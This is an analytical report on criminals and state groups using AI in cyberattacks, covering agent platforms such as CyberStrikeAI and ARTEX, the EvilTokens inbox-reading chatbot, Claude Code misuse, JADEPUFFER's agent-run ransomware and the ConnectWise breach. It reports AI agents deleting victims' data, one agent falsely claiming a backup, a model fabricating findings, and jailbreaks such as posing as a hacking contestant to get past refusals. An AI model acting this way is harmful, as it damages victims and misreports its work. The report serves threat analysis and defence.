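On 1 December 2026, Maniath and Jasmin (2026), in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, described an intrusion that moved much faster than this. The victim, an internet service provider that Microsoft doesn't name, ran a custom web application written in PHP on an internet-facing Linux server. The attackers could run commands through the application. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), Microsoft names no catalogued software flaw that let them in.

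The attackers first ran commands to find out what kind of machine they were on, which account they had and how the server restricted PHP. They then went straight to the parts of the application that handled the database. They read the application's security settings, database connection details and routines for decoding stored passwords. With the recovered login details and the application's database code, they could query a database on another machine.

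The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the attackers were querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered. The records contained names, addresses, telephone numbers, account numbers and equipment identifiers.

The attackers also found related web applications through the first server's configuration files. They sent test requests to these applications, found one that accepted uploaded files, and used it to plant web shells, which are hidden scripts that let someone control a server remotely. Within 13 minutes they had web shells on three more servers.

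Other programs followed, but these servers' attempts to connect directly to the outside failed. Within minutes the attackers had found a server that could connect to the outside and made it a relay for the others. Geller (2026), in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*, reports that the whole intrusion took only a few hours and that many activities happened at the same time.

The seven-minute figure starts from the first *recovered* command, so the attackers had longer to prepare if they had looked around earlier and investigators found no trace of it. ThreatRoundup nevertheless tells the provider's customers that the attackers went from their first foothold to customer data in minutes.

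Microsoft links the intrusion to AI because the compromised machines contacted an outside server that was hosting a control panel for CyberStrikeAI at the time. CyberStrikeAI is a platform for penetration testing, in which an organisation has people break into its own systems to find weaknesses. The platform uses AI agents to plan the work and also manages web shells and compromised machines. Its source code was public, so anyone could run a private copy.

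ThreatBook bought the platform in late September. In November, it announced that it was discontinuing the platform because attackers had abused it. Discontinuing it doesn't disable copies that people have already downloaded. It would also have made little difference to this attacker, who had replaced the control panel with a renamed version of ARTEX, another AI testing platform. Microsoft says the replacement alone doesn't link this intrusion to other attacks that used ARTEX.

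### Corrections after each failure

Most of the individual techniques were familiar. Microsoft considers the attackers' reaction to failure more revealing, because they kept changing one detail after another based on the last result.

When a database login failed, the attackers tried a different account, service name or network route. Once they could read the database, they looked at its structure, counted the records and took samples. They then combined information from several tables to get fuller details of each subscriber.

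The attackers also repaired their own tools during the intrusion. One small program, which extracted network addresses from text, mishandled capital letters, spacing and entries with several addresses. They fixed it and used the results in other tasks. They changed how long a program for testing databases waited and how much it printed. They also wrote a program for communicating with network equipment and tried it on a simulated reply before using it.

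Microsoft didn't see any AI agent's instructions or reasoning. It says the control panel "doesn't show how each action was performed" or how the operator and the AI divided the work. The activity resembles an agent's, because agents check each result before they act again, but an agent may not have done all of it.

In the passages that The Hacker News and Geller quote, Microsoft says "the operation" inspected a server and planted web shells, without specifying whether a person or an AI model did it.

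### Seven intrusions with similar habits

Microsoft found seven similar intrusions. According to ThreatRoundup, the victims were a government organisation, a retailer, a telecommunications and payments company, a national rail operator, a business school, a university and a shared web-hosting provider.

The attackers entered through several kinds of web software and looked for passwords, business data and ways into the systems that control employees' accounts. They searched at least one victim's systems for gift cards, which are easy to turn into money. They also requested temporary login details for cloud services and sent stolen data to online services that programmers use for automatic notifications. A company might not block these services because its own software uses them.

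The attackers in the seven intrusions labelled tasks with identifiers in the same way, wrote commands in a similar style, and followed the same pattern of trying something, failing and correcting it. Microsoft doesn't attribute the intrusions to one operator or campaign, and hasn't confirmed that any of them involved CyberStrikeAI.

This caution is sensible. If two unrelated criminals download the same agent platform, their commands may well look alike because the platform labels tasks the same way for both. The resemblance is therefore better evidence of similar tools than of a single group. The seven attacks also don't show how common such attacks are, since analysts presumably found them by looking for habits they already knew.

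### What skilled people could have done without AI

People were breaking into servers and stealing databases long before AI agents existed. Most of the traces at the internet provider can be explained without AI.

| Trace | Why it suggests AI | How people could have left it |
|---|---|---|
| The compromised machines contacted a server with a CyberStrikeAI control panel | The platform uses AI agents to plan attacks | An operator could use only its functions for managing web shells and compromised machines |
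| The attackers queried subscriber records after seven minutes | They first had to make sense of a custom application | They could have studied the application on an earlier visit |
| They collected data, spread and built a relay at the same time | One person would struggle to do all three | A small team could divide the work, with scripts running in the background |
| They kept correcting errors | A simple script stops or repeats its mistake | Correcting errors is a large part of any skilled attacker's work |
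| They labelled tasks with identifiers | Agent software often tracks its tasks this way | So does much ordinary automation |

The control panel is the best evidence in the table because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about style or speed. It shows only that the AI was available, though someone running an AI attack platform probably used its AI.

The other traces are more persuasive together than separately. A prepared script can work much faster than a person, but it can't fix itself when a custom application returns something unexpected. A skilled person can fix the script, but would need time to read the code and could give full attention to only one problem at a time. An agent platform would let an attacker work fast, make continual repairs and run several tasks in parallel in an unfamiliar system.

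A well-prepared team could still have done it. The simulated reply is a little harder to explain if so, since someone in a hurry might try the new program on the real equipment. But a careful attacker might avoid that, because a badly formed request could crash the equipment or raise an alarm.

Microsoft concludes that AI sped up the cycle of failure and correction, but that the evidence doesn't establish that the AI acted fully autonomously. This seems about right. The operator may have typed in a target and left the rest to the AI, or may have approved every step. Investigators would need the records from the operator's copy of CyberStrikeAI or from whichever company supplied the model to find out.

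### Putting a price on stolen data

According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft describes the objective of these intrusions as data and access. Attackers who want money still have to work out what the data is worth and to whom, which can take longer than stealing it. If the gang copies 400,000 files from the wholesaler, none of its four members will want to read them, and some files may be in languages none of them knows.

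A language model can search a company's files for a contract that the company would hate its competitors to see, or an insurance policy that covers ransom payments. It doesn't have to be very reliable at this, because if it wrongly marks 20 dull contracts as valuable, someone only wastes a little time reading them. Sending an intruder's program to the wrong server is a more serious mistake because it may reveal the intrusion.

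Anthropic documented such a case in its threat report of August 2025. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, and government and religious institutions. Ransomware gangs usually encrypt their victims' files, but this criminal instead threatened to publish the stolen data. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

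Claude helped to find vulnerable systems, collect passwords and get into networks. It also decided which data to take. After the theft, it analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote alarming ransom notes to display on their machines.

Anthropic could examine how the criminal used Claude, so it had the kind of evidence that Microsoft lacked in December. It reported the size of the demands but not how much the victims paid, so the case doesn't show whether Claude set ransoms well. Anthropic also published a detailed plan for making money from one victim's data, which its own staff simulated to illustrate the kind of advice the criminal received.

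### A paid service for reading stolen email

EvilTokens offered similar help to people who couldn't or didn't want to set it up themselves. Its operators launched it in February 2026 and sold access through the messaging service Telegram for $1,500 to join and then $500 a month. Microsoft's technical post *Unmasking EvilTokens* (22 September 2026) describes it as one of the top phishing services, with AI-assisted lures and automated infrastructure.

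The service helped its customers use device codes to get into email accounts, as in the campaign Microsoft described in April. Customers could keep their access even if the victim changed the password.

The main attraction was a chatbot that went through the stolen inbox. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reports that it could summarise and translate emails, work out people's roles in the organisation and find conversations about money. Customers could use ready-made prompts to look for wire transfers and supplier invoices, identify the company's "money movers" and choose the best person to impersonate. The chatbot could then draft the fraudulent message.

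Suppose a customer gets into the inbox of the wholesaler's warehouse manager. They could easily search for "invoice" without AI, but might get 3,000 emails. The chatbot could find a supplier about to send a large bill, detect that the finance manager always pays that supplier after a short note from the warehouse, and write the note. A patient criminal could find the same pattern by reading the emails, but Microsoft says this used to take days or weeks, and that EvilTokens largely automated it and cut the time to minutes.

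Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at more than 10,000 organisations. That is about 1.2 inboxes per organisation, so most probably lost control of only one account. The analysis was useful partly because a criminal with one inbox has to learn about the whole organisation from it.

But the 12,000 figure measures break-ins. It doesn't show how many of the inboxes customers had the chatbot analyse, or how many analyses led to a theft. The known losses are small relative to the number of victims. *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked at least 13 complaints to the FBI to EvilTokens, with total losses of about $1.7 million, or roughly $130,000 per complaint. Microsoft calls the total conservative because many victims don't report fraud and investigators can't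 always tell which service the criminals used.

The operators also earned less than their prices would imply. A Microsoft spokesperson told Kapko that about 1,000 criminals had used the service. If they had all paid the joining fee, the operators would have earned $1.5 million before any subscriptions. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, traced about $1.1 million from more than 700 payment addresses up to June 2026.

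That comes to about $1,570 per address, barely more than the joining fee. Perhaps many customers tried the service and left, which would suggest that its advice was less profitable than advertised. But customers may also have shared accounts, received discounts, joined after June or paid in ways that Coinbase couldn't trace.

On 15 September, Microsoft and its partners used a US court order to seize 50 websites belonging to the service. They also disabled further domains, 150 according to Greig and more than 175 according to Kapko. On 18 September, London police arrested two men whom Microsoft had identified as the operators, and later released them on bail. Investigators found that AI had written much of the service's code and that the service used several companies' models. OpenAI helped with the takedown, but Microsoft wouldn't name the other model providers.

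Steven Masada, head of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, said AI had helped EvilTokens' customers decide whom to target and impersonate. In March, Microsoft had said that people kept control of targeting. Customers still had control in the sense that they could ignore the chatbot's suggestions, but someone who clicks a ready-made prompt and takes the first name on the list has left most of the decision to the model.

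### From advice to action

Microsoft wrote in March that AI advised human operators on lateral movement but didn't carry it out itself. In the December case, however, the attackers found a way to upload files and used it against three servers within minutes, and an AI platform most likely issued at least some of the commands.

In March 2026, Microsoft described attackers who had AI interpret an error message after a failed attempt to gain more privileges. An agent platform connects the same model to the compromised machine, so the model receives the message directly and can act on its own interpretation. The model may not need many new abilities to work this way. The attacker no longer has to relay information, which removes much of the delay but also a chance to notice that the model is wrong.

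The difference is partly due to what Microsoft had seen and chosen to publish. By August 2025, seven months before Microsoft compared AI to a research assistant, one criminal with 17 victims had used Claude Code to act inside victims' networks. That case doesn't contradict Microsoft's statement that it had not seen agents used on a large scale, but it does mean that the March description of post-compromise work was incomplete when published.

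Attackers also still use AI for advice. EvilTokens sold such advice until September 2026, and it may be all a criminal needs for fraud. A false payment request requires one convincing email to the right person, so having an agent run hundreds of commands on the company's servers would add little.

In the attack on the internet provider, a person presumably chose the target and set up the control panel. The published evidence can't show how often that person had to step in afterwards.

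## Attacks carried out largely by AI agents

In its March 2026 report, Microsoft wrote that it had "not yet observed large-scale use of agentic AI by threat actors". It attributed this largely to operational constraints and the agents' unreliability. It had seen early experiments, such as Coral Sleet using agent tools to build fake companies. It thought agents might eventually refine phishing campaigns, adapt servers and look for new opportunities in public sources.

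That statement combines what Microsoft's analysts have observed with their explanation of why attackers held back. The explanation is harder for them to confirm, and they don't describe an attacker who tried an agent and gave up. It is still plausible, because long tasks give an agent many chances to fail.

### Why errors accumulate

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs it in a loop. Suppose the gang that broke into the veterinary wholesaler wants an agent to copy the customer database. The program sends the model this goal, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model outputs an action, such as listing the computers on the network. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit on time or money.

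A long attack will probably go wrong even if each step rarely does. The table gives the chance that an agent completes an attack, assuming that every step has to succeed, the steps fail independently and the agent never recovers from a mistake.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

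Real agents can do better than this because they can read an error message and try something else. If an agent gets 95% of steps right and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, it ends up completing 99% of steps correctly. Its chance of completing 50 steps then rises from 8% to 61%.

But an agent can only repair mistakes it notices. It can notice a rejected password because that produces an error message. If it wrongly decides that a test server holds the wholesaler's customer database, it may get no error message and spend the rest of the attack stealing test data.

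Using an agent presumably carries much the same operational risk as using malware that calls an AI model, since a mistake may alert the victim. An agent might also delete data that the attackers wanted to sell.

These problems matter less to an attacker who can tolerate many failures. An agent that completes only 8% of its attacks would succeed against about 24 of 300 companies. That may be enough for a criminal if each attempt is cheap and the other companies don't learn of the failed attacks.

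### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, four months before Microsoft's report, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign carried out largely by its own model. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them.

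People chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as checking passwords or extracting data, and gave these tasks to Claude. Anthropic said that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few important decisions in each attack.

Claude also made the kind of mistakes one would expect from Microsoft's explanation. Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". The attackers therefore had to check its results, which reduced the time they saved.

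Other researchers thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated the AI's independence in the campaign and played down the human involvement, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. They thought the case mostly confirmed what security professionals already knew, that AI tools speed up attacks.

Much of this dispute depends on what the percentage measures. Suppose the gang chooses the wholesaler, has an agent run 95 of the 100 commands in the attack, and then decides which data to steal. Measured by commands, the agent did 95% of the work, even though the gang made the decisions that matter most to the wholesaler. Anthropic's figure is a share of the technical work, so people could still have made nearly all the important decisions.

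The software around Claude also makes the figure harder to interpret. In the passage that Briefly quotes, Anthropic says the model acted on "the human operators' instructions" while that software kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. So some of what looks like the model's planning may have been ordinary programming by the attackers.

Anthropic could see how the attackers used Claude, but it didn't publish the full records, so outsiders can't recalculate the 80–90%.

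The campaign doesn't strictly contradict Microsoft's March statement, because Microsoft wrote about what it had observed itself, and one group with about 30 targets may not count as large-scale use. However, Microsoft also described attackers' use of agents as early experimentation. That understates how seriously attackers were already using them, since the espionage campaign had already broken into real organisations.

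### JADEPUFFER and the lost key

The security company Sysdig reported a more destructive case on 1 July 2026. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) considers it the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. Sysdig named the operator JADEPUFFER.

The attack began on an internet-facing server running Langflow, a tool for building applications that use language models. The agent got in through a known flaw, then searched for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI and cloud services. It tried default passwords on neighbouring services and set the server to contact the attacker every 30 minutes.

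The real target was a separate company server with a database and a service that stored settings for the company's applications. The agent encrypted all 1,342 settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had already backed up the data elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of this.

The agent also made a mistake that should have ruined the extortion. It generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim couldn't have recovered the settings even by paying.

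Clark thinks a language model ran the attack, partly because the agent's throwaway commands contained chatty comments, as did Coral Sleet's malware. The comments included explanations of which databases offered the best return.

The speed of one correction is better evidence. The agent created an administrator account for itself, but the login failed. It tested two possible causes and, 31 seconds after the failure, sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account and rebuilt it differently. The next login worked. The repair was too specific for most prepared scripts and probably too fast for a person.

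Clark also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the agent read text planted on the target and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. The planted text suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy, which would also explain how Sysdig collected more than 600 of the attacker's payloads.

Clark's fourth piece of evidence is much weaker because, as he acknowledges, he can't tell whether the model or the operator supplied the Bitcoin address in the ransom note. The address appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, so the operator may have supplied it.

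The first three pieces make a good case that an AI agent carried out the technical work, but they don't show that it chose the victim. According to AInauten's *The ‘first’ AI-run ransomware attack still needed a human*, Sysdig says a person chose the victim, set up the servers for the attack and supplied stolen login details. In the July report, Clark had said only that the origin of the database login was unknown.

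*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports that Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel, also emphasised the person directing the model. Walton thought the operator looked distinctly unskilled, citing the lost decryption key, which left the victim of the automated extortion attack with little reason to pay.

A second attack in July avoided that problem. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the operator returned to the same Langflow server with ENCFORGE, a compiled ransomware program that locked its encryption key with a second key. The operator could keep this second key and so restore the files after a payment. ENCFORGE targeted about 180 types of file, including trained AI models. The contact address was the same as in the first attack.

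The agent first failed to download ENCFORGE onto the server. It then wrote a series of scripts to move the program there another way, correcting a fault in each version, and had a working method in under five and a half minutes. It is less clear whether an AI wrote ENCFORGE itself. The change from throwaway scripts to a reusable program suggests that someone was putting work into further attacks and may have learned from the first one.

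### Eighteen hours in a cloud account

Microsoft linked JADEPUFFER to an attack on one of its cloud customers and named the activity Storm-3168. Weizman and Mudi (2026) described the attack as "agentic-driven" in *Storm-3168*, a Microsoft post of 25 September. The attack took place in early June, before Sysdig's first report.

The attackers used two compromised service principals, which are accounts that programs, rather than people, use to sign in to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The wholesaler's ordering website, for example, could use one to save photographs in cloud storage. An attacker who gets the account's login details can use all of its permissions, including any that the website doesn't need.

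According to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026), the attackers used the first account to make more than 300 requests for information about the victim's systems over almost 16 hours. About 90 minutes in, they used the second account to list machines and resource groups in two subscriptions within five seconds.

After the 16 hours, the attackers searched for login details in the settings of the victim's applications. They then carried out more than 150 operations in 35 minutes, all meant to destroy something or collect credentials. The deletions took about seven minutes and included more than 100 attempts to remove storage accounts, which hold Azure customers' files and other data. The attackers deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted.

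The attackers also tried to delete several databases, but every attempt failed because the requests used a version of Azure's interface that didn't support that kind of database. This is odd for an agent that had supposedly become more capable. JADEPUFFER's agent diagnosed a failed login in 31 seconds, and an agent with the same ability should have been able to look up a supported version. Perhaps it was a different agent, or it had already done enough damage to satisfy the operator.

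The timings alone are weak evidence of AI. Over 300 requests in 16 hours is about one every three minutes, which a person could manage. A deletion attempt every four seconds is too fast for someone typing each command, but a simple script could do it and would also repeat the same error for every database. The link to JADEPUFFER makes an agent more likely, because Sysdig had much better evidence of how that operator worked.

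It is also unclear whether a person ordered the deletions. An operator might have read the results of the 16-hour search and then told an agent to destroy everything it could, or the agent might have received the whole task at the start. Either could have left much the same records in Azure, but the agent would have had far more control over the damage in the second case.

### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise compromise

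In October 2026, Microsoft attributed a much larger operation to Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) reports that the group has been active since 2021 and mainly steals data. It usually gets in by trying common passwords on many accounts or exploiting software exposed to the internet. Once inside, it adds its own login details to applications the victim already trusts.

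From September, it automated such attacks with ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing. ARTEX coordinates several agents, which can use any AI model. Microsoft said the agents can work from reconnaissance to data theft "with little needed human interaction" (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*).

The group used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations in fields including defence, energy, government, law and semiconductors. People presumably chose these fields, because they suit a state interested in other countries' secrets. It is less clear who chose the individual organisations, since an operator could have supplied a list or asked the agents to find suitable ones.

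In multiple attacks, the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. Microsoft also said that most of the group's targeting failed, so this figure isn't an average across all its targets.

ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other businesses' computers. Its Cloud Backup product copies customers' data from Microsoft 365, which requires access to each customer's tenant, the organisation's separate account space in the cloud. Customers grant this access once so backups can run without anyone signing in.

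Storm-0940 gained control of several of the identities that ConnectWise's applications used to sign in. It could then sign in to a customer's tenant as the backup software. It didn't need to deceive an employee or guess a password there, because the customer had already approved the application. The group could try the same access against thousands of ConnectWise's customers.

If the wholesaler used Cloud Backup, it would have been exposed even if its finance manager had ignored every phishing email. In this part of the operation, ConnectWise's customer list largely determined the targets, so the agents didn't have to decide that the wholesaler was worth attacking.

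### Tenants reached and tenants breached

*Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that ARTEX helped the group "reach more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". Not all of these tenants were necessarily broken into.

Burke (2026) clarifies in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* that Storm-0940 tried to access more than 2,250 tenants, but that Microsoft didn't disclose how many it breached. The security company Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' infrastructure in more than 1,000 tenants, and the sign-ins appeared to succeed in more than 300 of them.

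Even those 300 may not all have been breaches. Jonathan Semon, an analyst at Huntress, warned that in some cases the application wasn't present in the tenant, so a successful sign-in didn't necessarily give the attackers access. The Huntress figures also can't be extrapolated to all 2,250 tenants, because the tenants Huntress could see may not have been typical.

The real number may never be known. The attackers could add new login details to other applications in a tenant, and these would still work after ConnectWise had secured its own product. A customer who only removed Cloud Backup might therefore leave the attackers with access. ConnectWise suspended the service on 17 October and ran training sessions every two hours, day and night, to help its partners look for signs of a breach.

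The sign-in rate is high, at about 48 attempts a second, but an ordinary program can manage that without AI. An agent would be more useful afterward, for example in working out which permissions the backup application has in a particular tenant and how to turn them into lasting access. Microsoft said that ARTEX accelerated the abuse of the compromised applications, but the number of sign-ins doesn't measure how much of the later work the agents did.

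A lot of effort seems to have been wasted. Greig reports more than 111,000 failed login attempts on 11 October alone. Nearly 98% of the activity resulted in lockout responses, meaning the system had stopped accepting attempts on the account. Forty-eight accounts each had more than 1,000 failures. Greig gives these figures in his account of the ConnectWise incident, but they seem to describe password guessing, which the group wouldn't have needed for the backup application.

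A careful attacker would stop trying a locked account, since further attempts achieve nothing and may attract attention. Either nobody was closely supervising this part of the operation, or the group didn't care about being noticed. Both explanations would fit Microsoft's concern about operational risk. The group still obtained privileged access at many organisations.

Microsoft connected the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940 by matching internet addresses that ConnectWise had published with addresses from its own investigations. The match helps to establish who was responsible, but not how the people and the agents divided the work. The best support for Microsoft's claim of AI use is that it had already been investigating attacks in which the same group used ARTEX.

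Attackers had also used ARTEX against financial institutions in South Korea and Japan, and the security company Zscaler found victims in dozens of industries across multiple countries. On 8 October the tool's developer announced that it would become closed source because of the misuse. As with CyberStrikeAI, this couldn't remove the copies people already had. ConnectWise shut down its backup service nine days later.

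### Secrets in public code

Attackers have also used ARTEX to look for a way in. On 5 November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers who used it to search GitHub for application secrets, the passwords that programs use to prove their identity to a cloud service. Programmers sometimes publish one by accident when they share their code.

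The wholesaler's developer might post some of the ordering website's code on GitHub and forget to remove the website's secret. An agent could find the secret, sign in to the wholesaler's tenant as the website and check its permissions. If they include reading email, the agent could start searching the finance manager's inbox. Microsoft says that agents then took various actions inside the compromised organisations.

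Simple programs have long been able to search public code for text that looks like a password. An agent can also read the surrounding code to find out which service the password is for, and then use it. This makes small companies easier to attack in bulk, because nobody has to decide whether each one is worth hours of work.

The attackers also chose their targets only indirectly. They decided to search for exposed secrets, but the victims depended on who had exposed secrets by mistake, and the attackers may not have heard of a company until an agent found its secret.

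### How long the March statement held

Microsoft published its statement on 6 March 2026. By 21 October, it was using nearly the opposite words in the headline *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). The statement was therefore accurate for at most seven and a half months, and probably for only about six, because Storm-0940 had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since September.

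The attacks on hundreds of other organisations are better evidence of large-scale use than the ConnectWise figures, because the attackers had to find a way into each organisation. Much of the scale in the ConnectWise figures came from access that one supplier already had. The June attack on the Azure customer came sooner, only three months after the report, but it was a single intrusion.

Later cases supported Microsoft's reasons for the statement more than the statement itself. Agents were still unreliable in those cases. One discarded the key its operator needed for extortion, the attackers in Azure failed to delete any databases, and most of Storm-0940's targeting was unsuccessful. But these failures did the attackers little harm. Storm-0940 could fail in most of its attempts and still get into many organisations, so it did not need to wait for agents that worked every time.

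## The February 2024 findings compared with those of March 2026

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft reported that state hackers were using chatbots mainly to look things up, translate and fix code. OpenAI published a shorter post the same day. In March 2026, Microsoft described attackers' early experiments with AI agents in a new report and added a notice to the top of the old one pointing readers to it, which makes it natural to read the two as a before and after.

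### Matching accounts to known attackers

Microsoft said the groups it was tracking included 160 state-backed groups and 50 ransomware groups. Its analysts and automated systems follow the servers and online identities these groups use. For this report, Microsoft told OpenAI about activity from infrastructure already linked to particular groups, and OpenAI closed the accounts it identified. Neither company said exactly which details they compared.

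Suppose the gang that attacked the veterinary wholesaler had used a rented server in an earlier attack that Microsoft investigated. If a member later used ChatGPT through that server, the two companies might connect the account to the gang, even if the member only asked for help with a spreadsheet. The method's main advantage is that the prompts don't have to look suspicious. But it would probably miss a member who used ChatGPT on a personal phone. It would also miss gangs that Microsoft didn't know about or that used another company's chatbot.

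The companies named five groups, all linked to states. Microsoft called the five a sample that best represented the techniques worth tracking and didn't say whether it had also found ransomware gangs, so it's hard to tell why the list included no criminal groups.

Neither company published the number of accounts or prompts. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, reported that the activity came mainly from Iran and North Korea and less from Russia and China. The two posts contain no figures to support that ranking, and two of the five groups were Chinese.

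### What the groups asked for

Microsoft described one Russian group, one Iranian group and two Chinese groups in addition to Emerald Sleet, the North Korean group that asked about think tanks and a known Windows flaw.

Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group that other companies call APT28 or Fancy Bear, asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging. Microsoft thought these questions might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine, so they may have had little to do with hacking. The group also asked for help with basic scripts, such as ones to handle files or run several tasks at once.

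Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, made the most openly hostile requests. It used models to write phishing emails, including one made to look like it came from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to an attacker-built website about feminism. The group also generated code to collect data from websites and to send information from a computer by email. Microsoft says the group tried to get help with avoiding detection and turning off antivirus software, but doesn't say how much help it received.

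Charcoal Typhoon, a Chinese group, has focused on targets in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal, and on people anywhere who oppose China's policies. It used AI models to research companies and security tools, write scripts, and translate messages that were probably meant for its targets. It also asked about advanced commands and deeper access to systems, which an attacker would need after breaking in.

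Salmon Typhoon, the other Chinese group, has a history of targeting US defence contractors. Throughout 2023 it used models much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, notable people, regional politics and other hackers. It also used them to translate technical papers and find coding errors. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the group researched common ways to hide a running program.

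### A refused request

Salmon Typhoon also asked for help with code that Microsoft thought might have a malicious purpose, and the model declined. Microsoft doesn't describe the code or say whether the group tried again with different wording. The group already had malware of its own, so the refusal probably didn't hinder it much.

Later cases show that attackers can get around such a refusal. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked attacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already compromised. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer, but the attacker then pretended to be taking part in a hacking competition and got useful information. By March 2026, Coral Sleet had jailbroken a model to produce malware, and Vlad H. called jailbreaking "honestly trivial" on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast.

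That is probably too strong as a general rule. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that Gemini had refused to build prohibited tools for UNC795, a Chinese group that used it several days a week. The refusals didn't make Gemini useless to the group, which kept using it to fix code and do research.

### Nine categories of misuse

Microsoft ended the 2024 report with a list of nine categories of misuse. It wanted to add such categories to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue or to ATLAS, a similar catalogue for AI systems. The table compares the list with the labels Microsoft gave to the five groups' requests.

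| Category | What the attacker uses a model for | Groups with that label |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Learning about technologies and their possible weaknesses | Forest Blizzard, Emerald Sleet, Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving scripts | All five |
| LLM-aided development | Building programs, including malware | None |
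| LLM-supported social engineering | Translating and communicating with targets | Emerald Sleet, Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding software flaws | Emerald Sleet |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Creating and refining payloads | None |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making malicious activity look normal | Crimson Sandstorm |
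| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting around protections such as two-factor authentication | None |
| LLM-advised resource development | Developing or changing tools, planning operations | None |

The nine categories are a poor summary of what Microsoft had seen. Four have no example among the five groups, because Microsoft also included "other potential misuse", and Microsoft gave the Chinese groups two labels, for help with operational commands and for technical translation, that aren't on the list. The labels also make some modest requests sound grander than they were, since "LLM-enhanced scripting techniques" includes help with basic scripts.

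The four empty categories were more useful as predictions. By March 2026, Coral Sleet's malware and tools fitted three of them: development, payload crafting and resource development. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a case that fits the fourth. Criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, which let them bypass two-factor authentication if they already had a valid password. Google was highly confident that they had used AI to find the flaw and write the exploit.

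### No new techniques and no significant attacks

In 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI had not yet seen "particularly novel or unique" attack techniques resulting from the use of AI. Microsoft said attackers were using language models like any other productivity tool, and described their activity as early and incremental.

Microsoft also said in February 2024 that the research had found no significant attacks using "the LLMs we monitor closely". That wording greatly limits the finding, because it leaves out attacks using other models. As Bajak noted, all the activity Microsoft and OpenAI had detected involved their own models, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Microsoft also never defined "significant", and didn't report whether anyone had sent the phishing emails or run the scripts.

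OpenAI thought the five groups' activities were consistent with its earlier tests with outside security experts, in which GPT-4 had offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious tasks beyond what people could do with publicly available tools that didn't use AI. This conclusion was reasonable for the groups' requests, which they could mostly have met with a search engine, a dictionary and a programming manual. It was less informative about how much time the groups saved. It also applied only to the models available then, and the exploit that Google described in May 2026 shows that it can't be relied on for later ones.

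Some experts were less reassured. Edward Amoroso, a professor at New York University and former chief security officer of AT&T, told Bajak that language models might not be an obvious threat yet but would eventually become one of the most powerful weapons of every nation's military. Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, asked why Microsoft was selling defensive tools for a problem it was helping to create instead of making the models more secure.

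### Microsoft's four principles

Microsoft also announced four principles for dealing with the use of AI by state-backed hackers and manipulators and by the criminal syndicates it tracks.

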